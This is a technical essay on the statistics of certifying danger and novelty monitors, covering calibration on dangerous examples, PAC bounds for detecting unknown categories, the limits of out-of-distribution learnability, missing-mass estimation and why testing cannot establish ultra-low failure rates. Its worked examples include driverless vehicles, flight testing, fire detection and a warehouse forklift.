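Dangerous events can also be related. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) describes two of its driverless cars hitting the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Nobody was hurt. The incident shows how one unusual situation can cause the same error in several vehicles that run the same software, although Waymo's cars had no conformal warning system of this kind.

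Luo and colleagues report that miss rates varied between random splits of the Lyft data with variances of roughly 0.001 to 0.0024. These correspond to standard deviations of 3 to 5 percentage points, which is a lot when the targets are 2% to 10%. They consider this variation small and argue that fleet owners need not be overly concerned, as long as situations are not inherently highly correlated. But they took only one trajectory from each driving scene and shuffled the scenes, which removes most of the correlations a real fleet would face, such as when many cars drive through the same storm.

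More broadly, they argue that some guarantee "is better than none" because standard guarantees assume independent data, which driving rarely provides. That is reasonable for one driver, or for a company estimating its average losses, but the guarantee is much less useful to someone who must prevent a day on which most warnings fail. An average miss rate of 5% implies only that the chance of missing at least half of the dangers is at most 10%.

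### Twenty cases or fifty-nine

The 5% limit from 19 dangerous cases and the binomial bound's 59 failure-free trials are both right, because they support different claims, just as they do for false alarms. With 19, the limit applies to the average across developers. With 59, a developer can claim "below 5%" for one particular monitor with 95% confidence. If the threshold is the lowest calibration score and there are no ties, the results are:

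| Dangerous cases | Average miss rate across developers | Developers whose miss rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5.0% | 38% |
| 30 | 3.2% | 21% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 4.8% |

*Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) gives a general method for setting a threshold that keeps the miss rate at or below α with confidence 1 − δ. The method needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) dangerous cases and assumes that they are independent draws from the same distribution as future dangers.

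Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, describe a common nuclear industry rule that also uses the number 59: run a simulation 59 times to obtain a limit that covers 95% of outcomes with 95% confidence. They warn that such limits tend to be much too cautious, which in a warning system means more false alarms. In the Gaussian example with a shift of 3, the median false-alarm rate is about 12% with 19 calibration cases and 23% with 59.

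Luo and colleagues overstate how much data their method saves. They compare it with a formula from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires log(1/δ)/(2ε²) examples, or about 600 for a 5% limit on misses (ε) with 95% confidence (1 − δ). Hoeffding's inequality is very loose when misses are rare, and the exact binomial calculation gives 59. Their method's average guarantee therefore requires about a third as many examples, rather than the thirtieth implied by their comparison.

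Some dangers can be too rare to supply enough examples for a 5% limit on misses, which takes at least 59 at 95% confidence or 45 at 90%. Tong and colleagues applied their method to records used to predict state-led mass killings. Only 60 of the 6,365 observations preceded a mass killing, and the method reserves half of those for setting the threshold. Those 30 are too few for a 5% limit at either confidence level. For their best model, they suggest a 20% limit on misses with 90% confidence, if users can accept a false-alarm rate of up to 40%.

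### A warning for test pilots

Test pilots fly demanding maneuvers in aircraft whose behavior engineers only partly understand, and they need to know when to abort. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor calibrated on simulated flights that became unsafe. In each simulation, the pilot pushes the rudder fully one way and then the other, for a second each. The aircraft's parameters vary randomly from flight to flight. A flight becomes unsafe if its sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the monitor must give a warning at least 0.25 seconds before that.

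The monitor uses the last three readings to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead. It measures the squared distance from this prediction to the nearest example from an unsafe flight and subtracts the squared distance to the nearest example from a safe flight. A low result means the aircraft looks close to danger. The monitor converts the result to a p-value, which the pilot can watch during the flight.

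This p-value has the opposite meaning from a novelty monitor's. It measures how often a flight about to become unsafe would look as safe as this one, so a small value is reassuring. The monitor warns when the p-value reaches the chosen miss rate, ε.

Feldman and colleagues fitted the monitor ten times, with 50 unsafe flights each time, and tested it on 500 simulated trajectories. Its average miss rate stayed below the target throughout the range they tested. A simpler monitor based only on predicted sideways acceleration gave fewer false warnings, but its average miss rate slightly exceeded the target, which they attribute to averaging over so few fits. Their method is meant for cases where engineers can recognize an unsafe flight afterward but can't write down a simple limit in advance. With 50 unsafe flights, the smallest useful target is 1/51, or about 2%, because below that the monitor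 would always give a warning.

The guarantee assumes that the real aircraft is one more random draw from the simulated range of parameters. If the real aircraft handles in a way that the simulation doesn't reproduce, the bound doesn't apply. The experiment also had no human pilots, so it did not test whether 0.25 seconds is enough time for a pilot to respond.

### Fire and smoke

In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (November 2026), Sandireddy calibrated two publicly available image detectors, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s, on photographs containing fire or smoke. The detectors draw boxes around anything that looks like fire or smoke and give each box a confidence level. The simplest alarm compares the highest confidence in the image with a threshold. With the same fixed threshold of 0.5, YOLOv8n missed 17.3% of the fire and smoke images and YOLOv5s missed 8.4%.

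Sandireddy then set a separate threshold for each detector from half of the 4,306 test images and measured errors on the other half. Averages over 200 random splits were:

| Detector | Target miss rate | Measured miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 10% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| | 5% | 4.8% | 2.3% |
| | 1% | 0.9% | 9.2% |
| YOLOv5s | 10% | 9.9% | 0.8% |
| | 5% | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| | 1% | 0.9% | 6.9% |

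False alarms rise steeply at the 1% target because the detectors draw no box on some fire and smoke images, even at a confidence of 0.001. Those images score zero, so the threshold has to drop almost to zero to catch most of the remaining ones. If more than 1% of fire and smoke images scored zero, meeting a 1% target would require sounding the alarm on every image. Another version of the score ignored very small boxes, which removed evidence of distant fires. Its false-alarm rates at the 1% target were 19.1% and 21.9%.

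The guarantee averages over all fire and smoke images. At the 5% target, both detectors caught more than 99% of images showing fire and smoke together, but only 91.8% and 91.4% of those showing smoke alone. Gaia, the organization behind the dataset, lists 5,867 smoke-only images among the 11,689 with fire or smoke, or about half. If every danger at a site first appeared as smoke alone, the detectors would miss more than 8% of those early images, not 5%. Calibrating separately for smoke-only images would fix this but cause more false alarms.

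### Are future dangers like the collected ones?

These studies draw their calibration and test cases from the same dataset or simulator, so their results confirm that the method works when its exchangeability assumption holds. In use, the next danger must be exchangeable with the ones the developer collected, which is doubtful given how people collect examples of danger.

Simulated dangers can differ from real ones. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) measured this kind of gap in software that estimates a spacecraft's orientation from a photograph. Its prediction regions, calibrated on 1,000 synthetic images with a 90% target, contained the true orientation in only 9–13% of real images under one kind of lighting and 21–27% under another. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) notes that the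 regions still look plausible when this happens, so the output gives no warning. Both papers concern prediction regions rather than alarms, but a miss bound calibrated in simulation also assumes that simulated examples are distributed like real ones.

Staged dangers can be too easy or too uniform. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organization, tests collision warnings by driving cars toward dummy vehicles. *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023) reports on five cars that had earned IIHS's top rating in an older test with a dummy passenger car. In new tests at higher speeds, they warned the driver in about nine out of ten trials with the standard car dummy, but in only about seven out of ten with motorcycle dummies and fewer than eight out of ten with a school bus, a fire truck and two kinds of large trailer.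 *The Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning Systems* (2024), the study behind these results, adds that warnings for vehicles other than passenger cars also came later. The difference matters because a motorcycle or a medium or heavy truck is the struck vehicle in about 43% of fatal rear-end crashes caused by passenger vehicles. In a later round of tests, described in IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention*, every car rated poor hit the motorcycle dummy even at 31 mph.

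Some of the fire images also come from staged events. *AusSmoke meets MultiNatSmoke* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the dataset's sources, which include legal fire simulations at a technology park in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, and surveillance cameras overlooking a university and a state park. The paper also reports how well software that outlines smoke works in a new country. Software trained only on US images had an average overlap with the true smoke regions of 39% on Australian images, compared with 47% when the same number of training images came from several countries, none of them Australia. This suggests that smoke examples from one place may not represent smoke elsewhere, although overlap is not a miss rate.

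Previously reported dangers are real, but they include only those that somebody noticed. In the Gaussian example with a shift of 2, an old monitor with a threshold of 1.645 would have missed 36% of dangers. If the developer's records contain only the dangers that monitor caught, every recorded score is above 1.645. A new threshold set at the lowest recorded score would then miss at least 36% of all dangers, although the calculated limit is 5%. Collecting more reports of the same kind would not bring the miss rate below 36%.

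If the developer has examples of every kind of danger but in the wrong proportions, the miss rate can rise only by a limited amount. Suppose one kind makes up a quarter of the dangers from which the calibration cases are drawn. Even if all the misses fall on that kind, its miss rate is at most 5%/0.25 = 20%. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), which the flight monitor builds on, tested this with 25 dangerous examples and two kinds of failure. When the collected data included both kinds, the miss rate stayed near 5% even after their proportions changed. If one kind was absent from the data, though, the miss rate rose sharply as that kind became more common.

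Calibration on dangerous examples therefore bounds the miss rate for the kinds of danger that the examples represent. These can include inputs that are new to the model. If a car's vision system never saw motorcycles in training, a developer can still calibrate its collision warning on dangerous encounters with motorcycles. But the bound doesn't cover a kind of danger missing from the examples, and a monitor could miss every case of it.

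If a share q of future dangers belongs to such new kinds and the rest are exchangeable with the calibration cases, the overall miss rate is at most 5% × (1 − q) + q. With q = 10%, the bound is 14.5%. To use this formula, a developer needs to know how often new kinds of danger appear.

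## Unknown species in a sample: bounding misses without labelled novelties

Biologists count insects in freshwater samples to look for environmental change, and a classifier trained on the species can do the counting. A new sample usually contains species absent from the training data. A classifier with no category for them counts them as familiar species, which makes the survey's conclusions wrong. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) used this example in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* to introduce a way of bounding misses when nobody has labelled any novelties. They wanted a monitor that flags, say, 95% of the insects from unknown species for a scientist to examine, with as few false alarms as possible.

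The method uses two samples. The clean sample contains only known species. The mixed sample comes straight from the water and contains both known and unknown species, with no labels.

### Subtracting the familiar insects

Suppose a scientist knows that 100 of the 1,000 insects in a mixed sample belong to unknown species, but not which 100. At one candidate threshold, 80% of a clean sample of familiar insects score at or below it, as do 725 of the mixed insects. About 80% of the 900 familiar insects in the mixed sample, or 720, should fall in that range, leaving about five novel ones. A monitor that flags scores above this threshold would therefore miss about 5% of novel insects and flag about 20% of familiar ones.

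In general, let a be the novel fraction of the mixed sample. Let F_0(x), F_a(x) and F_m(x) be the shares of normal, novel and mixed inputs that score x or lower. Then

F_m(x) = (1 − a)F_0(x) + aF_a(x),

and solving for the novel part gives

F_a(x) = [F_m(x) − (1 − a)F_0(x)] / a.

F_a(x) is the miss rate of a monitor with threshold x. The developer estimates F_0 from the clean sample and F_m from the mixed one, chooses a target miss rate q, and sets the threshold at the highest observed score where the estimated F_a is at most q. As with calibration on labelled dangers, a poor score causes more false alarms but does not invalidate the miss bound.

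Dividing by a magnifies chance errors in the count. If chance had put 730 insects in the mixed sample at or below the threshold instead of 725, the estimated miss rate would have been 10% instead of 5%. With a = 1%, the same error of half a percentage point would have moved the estimate by 50 percentage points.

### The sample size

Liu and colleagues proved what is called a PAC guarantee, short for "probably approximately correct": with high probability, the result is close to the target. Suppose each sample contains n independent draws. If

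n > ½ ln[2/(1 − √(1 − δ))] × (1/ε)² × [(2 − a)/a]²,

then with probability at least 1 − δ the monitor's miss rate is at most q + ε.

The proof uses Pascal Massart's 1990 inequality, which limits how far the share of a sample below any threshold can differ from the true share, whatever the distribution. The estimate of F_a multiplies any error in F_m by 1/a and any error in F_0 by (1 − a)/a. These factors add to (2 − a)/a, so the estimate is within ε of the true curve everywhere if both measured curves are within aε/(2 − a) of theirs. For ε = 0.05, that is about 0.26 percentage points when a is 10% and 0.025 points when a is 1%. Because sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, a tenfold gain in accuracy takes about 100 times as much data.

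For 95% confidence and a margin ε of 5%, each sample needs about 315,000 examples if a = 10%, and about 35 million if a = 1%. The margin is added to the target q, so with q = 5% these samples guarantee a miss rate of at most 10%. A developer who wants a total of at most 5%, split equally between q and ε, needs about 1.26 million examples in each sample at a = 10%.

*PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022) extended the method and showed that the samples also bound the false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold. The developer can choose the miss rate and then find out the resulting false-alarm rate, but cannot choose both.

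### Where detection fell short

In their 2018 experiments, Liu and colleagues used far smaller samples than the theorem requires. They first generated artificial data with nine measurements per example. Normal measurements followed a standard Gaussian distribution, and novel examples had three or four of the nine raised by 3 on average. The score came from an Isolation Forest, which rates an example as more unusual the fewer random splits of the data it takes to separate it from the rest. With a known and a detection target of 95%, the average detection rates over 100 runs were:

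| Novel fraction | 100 examples per sample | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71.0% | 88.4% | 91.8% |
| 5% | 82.6% | 92.3% | 94.5% |
| 10% | 90.6% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 50% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 95.0% |

In the top-left cell, the mixed sample contains one novel example on average, so there is almost nothing to learn from.

The shortfalls don't contradict the theorem, which guarantees much less at these sample sizes. With 10,000 examples, a = 10% and 95% confidence, the margin is 28 percentage points, so the guaranteed detection rate is only 67%. With a = 1%, there is no guarantee at all. The theorem is also very conservative. Liu and colleagues calculate that it would require about 860,000 examples to guarantee the detection rate that 95 of the 100 runs reached with 10,000 examples at a = 10%.

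They then divided the classes of several public datasets into normal and novel ones, again with a 95% target:

| Dataset | Detected, a = 10% | False alarms, a = 10% | Detected, a = 40% | False alarms, a = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle sensors | 94.1% | 9.7% | 94.8% | 6.0% |
| Satellite images (Landsat) | 92.3% | 13.0% | 94.9% | 4.4% |
| Optical digits | 88.2% | 14.8% | 94.6% | 14.9% |
| Letters | 88.4% | 20.8% | 94.4% | 15.2% |
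| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 97.1% | 40.4% | 95.7% | 33.4% |
| Object photographs (Tiny ImageNet) | 90.2% | 62.0% | 94.8% | 66.9% |

Detection fell furthest short on the optical digits and letters, which had only 568 and 788 examples per sample. Tiny ImageNet had 10,000, and its problem was the score, which used a neural network's lack of confidence to detect novel images. The network had learned 200 kinds of object, and the novel images showed 800 others. The monitor flagged 62% of normal images and still missed almost a tenth of the novel ones. When Liu and colleagues repeated the non-image experiments for their 2022 paper, false-alarm rates ranged from 0.06% to 85%, depending on the dataset and the novel fraction.

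### An upper bound on the novel fraction

In practice nobody knows a exactly. An upper bound a′ is enough if the score ranks novelties, as a group, no lower than normal inputs. Formally, F_0(x) must be at least F_m(x) at every x, a condition that Liu and colleagues call admissibility. Using a′ in place of a turns the estimated curve into a blend of the two kinds of input:

[(a′ − a)F_0(x) + aF_a(x)] / a′.

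Under admissibility, this blend is never below F_a, so it overstates the miss rate and the developer sets a lower, safer threshold. The frozen camera described earlier could violate admissibility.

Overestimating a to be cautious can cause many more false alarms. In the 2018 experiments, overstating it by up to one percentage point raised detection by 1 to 5 points and false alarms by 1 to 34 points.

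Understating a removes the guarantee. Suppose 100 of 1,000 mixed insects are novel, but the developer assumes 50. To miss 5% of those 50, the developer looks for a threshold with 952.5 insects below it, made up of the 950 assumed to be familiar and 2.5 novel ones. If the score puts nearly all 900 truly familiar insects below that threshold, about 52.5 novel insects are also below it, and the monitor misses about half of the novel insects instead of 5%.

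The two samples alone can't supply the upper bound on a. In their 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues show that if a fits the data, so does every larger value up to 100%, because any number of the familiar-looking insects could belong to an unknown species. Methods for estimating a are usually designed to find the smallest value that fits, which errs in the dangerous direction. If three in ten novel insects have the same scores as familiar ones, such a method will tend to give 7% when a is 10%. A threshold set to miss 5% of the distinctive seven in ten could miss nearly all of the other three, for a total miss rate of about 33%. Liu and colleagues compared nine estimators and found that several gave usable results on their test data, but none provides a guaranteed upper bound without further assumptions.

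The bound has to come from earlier surveys, expert knowledge or inspection of a random part of the mixed sample. Inspection also produces labelled novelties, and by the binomial bound, 29 are enough to claim a miss rate below 10% with 95% confidence. If a = 10%, a scientist would find about 29 among 290 insects. A threshold set from so few novelties would probably cause more false alarms, but 290 inspections may be easier to arrange than two samples of 315,000.

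### One fixed source of novelties

The bound also assumes that future novelties come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample. It still holds if novelties become more or less common, but it does not cover a species that first arrives next year. Liu and colleagues consider this assumption appropriate for insect surveys but not for settings with an adversary, where they write that a PAC-style guarantee "does not make sense".

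As with labelled dangers, the bound applies only to the average miss rate across all kinds of novelty. A monitor with a 5% miss rate could miss every specimen of an invasive species that makes up 5% of the novel insects.

The subtraction also relies on familiar insects in the mixed sample having the same distribution of scores as those in the clean sample. In the first example, suppose 78% of the familiar insects in the new stream, rather than 80%, score at or below the threshold. They then account for 702 of the 725 insects in that range, and the other 23 are novel. The method still gives a miss rate of 5%, but the true rate is 23%.

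Wald and Saria, in *Birds of an Odd Feather*, studied this problem in hospitals. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, a Michigan hospital had to switch off a tool for predicting sepsis because it was wrongly flagging too many patients. A new group of patients had appeared, and the familiar population had also changed, because at first only people with urgent needs came in. Wald and Saria proved that, without assumptions about the distributions, every algorithm does no better than chance in some cases where a perfect rule exists.

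Their own method assumes that patient types that were rare in the old data have not become common among the familiar patients in the new data. It looks for a rule that flags as many new patients as possible while flagging at most a small, chosen share of old ones. In 12 of 15 tests on intensive-care records with simulated shifts, it was better than two rival methods at ranking novel patients above familiar ones. When the familiar population did not change, it was no better than the rivals.

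Wald and Saria's theorem bounds the overall error rate, not the miss rate. The overall rate can be low simply because novelties are rare. Novel patients made up 0.5% to 6% of the new data in their experiments.

### Learning from normal data alone

Developers often have to set a monitor before any novelties have appeared, even unlabelled ones. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask when normal data alone are enough. They specify which pairs of normal and novel distributions could occur. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on normal examples, approaches the lowest error rate its type of rule can achieve, at a known speed and for every permitted pair. This is stricter than Liu and colleagues' requirement because false alarms also count as errors.

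If every pair is permitted, detection is not learnable because some pairs overlap. Overlap also limits detection through the total variation distance. Suppose some familiar insects look exactly like some unknown ones. Whether flagging these look-alikes reduces total errors depends on how common the unknown ones are, and a clean sample contains no information about that. For monitors based on common types of neural network, with a single normal class, Fang and colleagues proved that any overlap in a permitted pair makes detection unlearnable.

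Ruling out overlap isn't enough either. Fang and colleagues proved this for rules with a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which includes most neural networks. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved it for all rules and disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Any finite set of normal examples leaves gaps, and novelties might occupy any of them. Accepting inputs in the gaps risks misses, and flagging them risks false alarms. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no algorithm can guarantee an expected error rate below a(1 − a) for every pair without overlap. When 10% of inputs are novelties, this bound is 9%, barely better than the 10% error rate of a monitor that never raises an alarm.

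They also relaxed the definition of learnability. Under their non-uniform version, the algorithm must eventually stop and be accurate, but nobody needs to know in advance how many examples it will take. Even this is impossible if the only assumption is that normal and novel inputs don't overlap. The two papers identify several further assumptions that do make detection learnable:

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | What it allows | How realistic it is |
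|---|---|---|
| The number of possible inputs is finite | Learnable if the rules are flexible enough | True of digital images, but a grey image of 28 × 28 pixels already has about 10^1888 possible versions |
| There are finitely many possible normal distributions, and for each, one rule is nearly the best for both its normal inputs and every permitted kind of novelty | Learnable | Doubtful outdoors, where light, weather and sensors vary continuously |
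| Normal and novel inputs together cover the whole input space, with no empty regions or sharp concentrations, and an available rule separates them perfectly | Learnable | Conceivable for a few measurements, but an attacker who repeats one input violates it |
| A known minimum distance separates normal and novel inputs | Learnable, with a known sample size if the normal region has a known maximum width | Plausible for a street photograph sent to an X-ray classifier, but not for a close relative of a known insect |
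| The density of either the normal or the novel inputs changes no faster than a known rate | The same | Hard to verify for novelties that nobody has seen |
| The normal region is convex, so that it contains every point between two normal inputs, and the normal inputs have a density | Learnable, but with no sample size known in advance | Poor for raw images, since a blend of two photographs rarely looks like a photograph |

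The minimum distance is the clearest example of how an assumption about novelties can replace labelled examples of them. If every novel input lies more than a distance τ from every normal one, a monitor can accept anything within τ of a normal training example and flag the rest. It will never miss a novelty, even with a single training example. More examples only reduce false alarms, and they can do so slowly. If normal inputs are spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and τ is 0.1, each example lets the monitor accept less than three ten-billionths of the cube. Reducing false alarms to 5% of normal inputs would take more than 3.7 billion examples.

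A developer can't use normal data to confirm that such a distance exists, because the claim is about inputs the developer has not seen. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on standard benchmarks because their novelties happen to have convenient properties such as this separation. Fang and colleagues regard novelties that closely resemble normal inputs as an open question, and conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

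## What certifying the detection of dangerous novelty would require

Data on normal inputs cannot show what future novelties will look like, so nobody can certify that a monitor detects novelty in general. A developer can only certify a claim about a named class of dangers. Suppose a company wants to run a driverless forklift with a monitor that warns of collisions. It might claim:

*During 2027, in the Leeds warehouse, version 3.1 of the monitor will miss at most 5% of the situations in which the forklift would otherwise hit a person. A miss means no alarm at least one second before impact. Confidence: 95%.*

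Each part needs its own evidence, and each can turn out to be wrong.

| Part of the claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute or void it |
|---|---|---|
| "would otherwise hit a person" | A written rule for judging each case, applied by people who don't see the monitor's score | An injury in a case that the rule classed as safe |
| "during 2027, in the Leeds warehouse" | Test cases with the same aisles, shifts, cameras and mix of people, and a log of changes | A new floor plan or camera that makes misses more common |
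| "version 3.1", "one second" | A frozen monitor and threshold, with a recorded time for every alarm | A software update, or alarms that come too late |
| "at most 5%" | Dangerous trials in which someone counts every miss | Clearly more than 5% misses in use |
| "95%" | Enough independent trials, such as 59 without a miss, with the number fixed beforehand | Trials that someone dropped or repeated after seeing the results |

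One miss does not refute a claimed miss rate of 5%. If the claim is true and 20 dangerous situations arise, the monitor has a 64% chance of missing at least one. It has less than a 2% chance of missing four or more, so four misses would be strong evidence against the claim. Before the forklift starts work, the company should set a limit on misses and decide what it will do if the monitor reaches it.

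Counting dangers gets harder once the monitor is in use. An alarm that stops the forklift also prevents the collision that would have shown the alarm was correct, so a correct alarm can look the same as a needless one. The company could first run the monitor silently on forklifts with human drivers and record when a driver had to brake hard, though a driverless forklift may face different dangers.

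Some limits on the setting are easier to enforce than to test. If the trials took place only in good light, a light sensor can stop the forklift when the warehouse gets too dark. This works for conditions that someone anticipated and a sensor can measure.

### Kinds of danger nobody has seen

The company can stage known dangers, such as a person stepping out from behind a shelf, but not dangers that nobody has imagined. If the 5% comes from staged dangers, the company also needs to know how many future dangers will be of new kinds.

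Incident records can provide an estimate of how likely the next incident is to be of a new kind. *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) defines the missing mass as the total probability of everything that has not yet appeared in a sample. The Good–Turing estimate of this quantity, which Alan Turing developed and I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the sample size. If 12 of 200 recorded incidents are the only one of their kind, the estimated probability that the next incident will be of a new kind is 6%.

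The reasoning is close to the ranking argument for conformal p-values. An incident is of a new kind relative to the other 199 exactly when it is the only one of its kind. If the incidents are exchangeable, the last to arrive was equally likely to be any of the 200, so the expected share of one-off incidents equals the probability that the 200th was of a new kind. The probability is slightly lower for the 201st, because it has one more earlier incident to match, but the average difference is at most 1/200, or half a percentage point.

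For a monitor that misses 5% of known kinds and every new one, the formula given earlier for new kinds of danger puts the total miss rate at

0.94 × 5% + 0.06 × 100% = 10.7%.

More than half of the misses come from the 6% of dangers that are new, and better detection of known kinds can't bring the total miss rate below 6%. A monitor may well detect some new kinds, but staged trials of known kinds don't show how many.

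The company wouldn't need this calculation if its trials were a random sample of future dangers and it had not used them to build the monitor. New kinds would then appear among the trials in their proper proportion, and the binomial bound would already cover them.

### The margin of error

An estimate based on 12 one-off incidents is imprecise. If the n incidents are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

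missing mass ≤ share of one-off incidents + (1 + √2) × √(ln(2/δ)/n).

The margin has two parts. The first allows for the missing mass being above its average. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which applies the Good–Turing estimate to facts in a language model's training data, gives a limit of exp(−nε²) on the probability that the missing mass exceeds its average by ε or more. The second part allows for an unusually low count of one-off incidents. Changing one incident changes that count by at most two, so McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result, limits the probability that the share of one-off incidents falls far below its average.

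With 200 incidents, the margin at 95% confidence is 33 percentage points, so the missing mass could be as high as 39% and the total miss rate as high as 42%. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 8,600 incidents.

A simpler method can give a tighter bound. The company uses the first 100 incidents to list the known kinds and treats the next 100 as trials. Suppose eight of those are of unlisted kinds. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the missing mass is then 14% at 95% confidence, and it still holds after all 200 incidents, because a longer record cannot increase it. The total miss rate is at most 0.86 × 5% + 14% = 18.3%. If the 5% for known kinds also has 95% confidence, the combined claim has at least 90% confidence.

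A better estimator would not remove much of this uncertainty. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the Good–Turing estimate has a worst-case average squared error of about 0.61/n, and no estimator can reduce that below about 0.25/n. With 200 incidents, these correspond to typical errors of about 5.5 and 3.5 percentage points, which are large compared with an estimate of 6%.

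The estimate can also be zero when a kind of danger is missing from the record. A kind that accounts for one incident in 1,000 will be absent from a record of 200 incidents 82% of the time. If every kind in the record appears at least twice, the estimate is zero. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that without assumptions about the distribution, the ratio of the estimate to the true missing mass need not approach 1 as the sample grows.

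### What counts as a kind

The estimate depends on how the company classifies incidents. If it files them all under "collision", no incident is the only one of its kind, and the estimate is zero. If it classifies them by the exact position of every box, each is unique, and the estimate is 100%.

Camera images don't come in natural kinds. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) uses distance instead, so the estimate becomes the share of sample points that lie farther than r from every other point. Choosing r raises the same problem, because a tiny r makes every image count as new and a huge r makes none count as new. A sensible classification groups dangers that the monitor detects about equally well, and the company has to choose it before counting.

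Exchangeability is also an assumption here. Next year's incidents must come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, and they won't if the warehouse starts storing a different product. The records must also be complete. If staff are less likely to report incidents they can't classify, the count of one-off incidents will be too low.

Even successful safety work changes the distribution. Suppose the company uses its records to prevent 90% of incidents of known kinds. A period that would have had 94 known and six new incidents now has 9.4 and six. New kinds have risen from 6% of dangers to 39%, and the same monitor's overall miss rate has risen from 10.7% to 42%, but the number of missed dangers has fallen from 10.7 to about 6.5. A safety case therefore needs to include both how often dangers arise and what share of them the monitor misses.

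### Why testing can't establish very low rates

If dangerous situations arise once every 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 5% of them, one goes undetected every 20,000 hours. Some industries require far lower failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite a requirement for civil airliners of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. They don't consider this excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

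If a monitor were the only protection against a danger that arises once every 1,000 hours, it would need a miss rate of at most one in a million to meet that requirement. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three million dangerous trials without a miss, according to the binomial bound.

Testing a whole system is no easier. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average to 114 years, but a single failure would still give a very imprecise estimate of the failure probability.

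Engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests by extrapolating from the bugs they found and fixed. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which a program's probability of failing on an input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of bug removal. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving ones that cause failures more and more rarely.

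Butler and Finelli describe one exception, a system that receives only one input a day. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure drops from over a million years to 1.3 years. A novelty monitor can also process recorded inputs quickly, but running it a million times on the same 200 incidents doesn't provide a million independent trials. Simulation can generate more dangers, but the simulation itself may not be trustworthy. Almost two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in their review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt becomes whether the test setup and the program that judges the results can be trusted.

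Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper also gives a simple rule for what a perfect test record is worth. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is an even chance that the system will run another 1,000 hours without one. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion hours of testing without a failure.

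### What earlier evidence adds

Developers rarely start with no opinion. They may have built similar systems before or followed a method with a good record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has produced an adequate product in all n attempts, and the observer had no prior opinion of the method, the probability that the next product is adequate is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For ten successes, that is 92%, far too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. A long failure-free test also helps, but not dramatically. In another of their examples, a developer who needs a median of a million hours to the first failure but can test for only 1,000 hours must essentially believe in the million hours before testing.

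Later researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference to use partial opinions without requiring a full prior distribution. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies it to autonomous vehicles. An engineer might be 80% confident that a failure rate is below some value but have no view on how the remaining 20% is distributed. The method uses whichever prior distribution consistent with this opinion gives the least favorable conclusion.

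For the forklift monitor, suppose engineers are 80% confident from earlier versions that the miss rate is at most 1%, and want to be 95% confident that it is at most 5%. The least favorable beliefs put 80% on a miss rate of exactly 1% and 20% on a rate just above 5%. After n dangerous trials without a miss, the odds in favor of the claim are

(0.80 × 0.99ⁿ) / (0.20 × 0.95ⁿ),

which reach the required 19 to 1 at n = 38. That is a useful saving on the 59 trials needed without prior evidence, although the 95% now measures a degree of belief instead of how often a procedure succeeds. With only 50% initial confidence, the method needs 72 trials, so a weak opinion combined with so much caution about the rest saves nothing.

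Prior confidence reduces the number of trials needed, but not by enough to make extreme claims feasible. If the engineers are 80% confident that the miss rate is at most one in ten million, and want 95% confidence that it is at most one in a million, they need about 1.7 million trials instead of three million. They also need grounds for their 80% confidence. Past products are evidence only if the new one belongs to the same population, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

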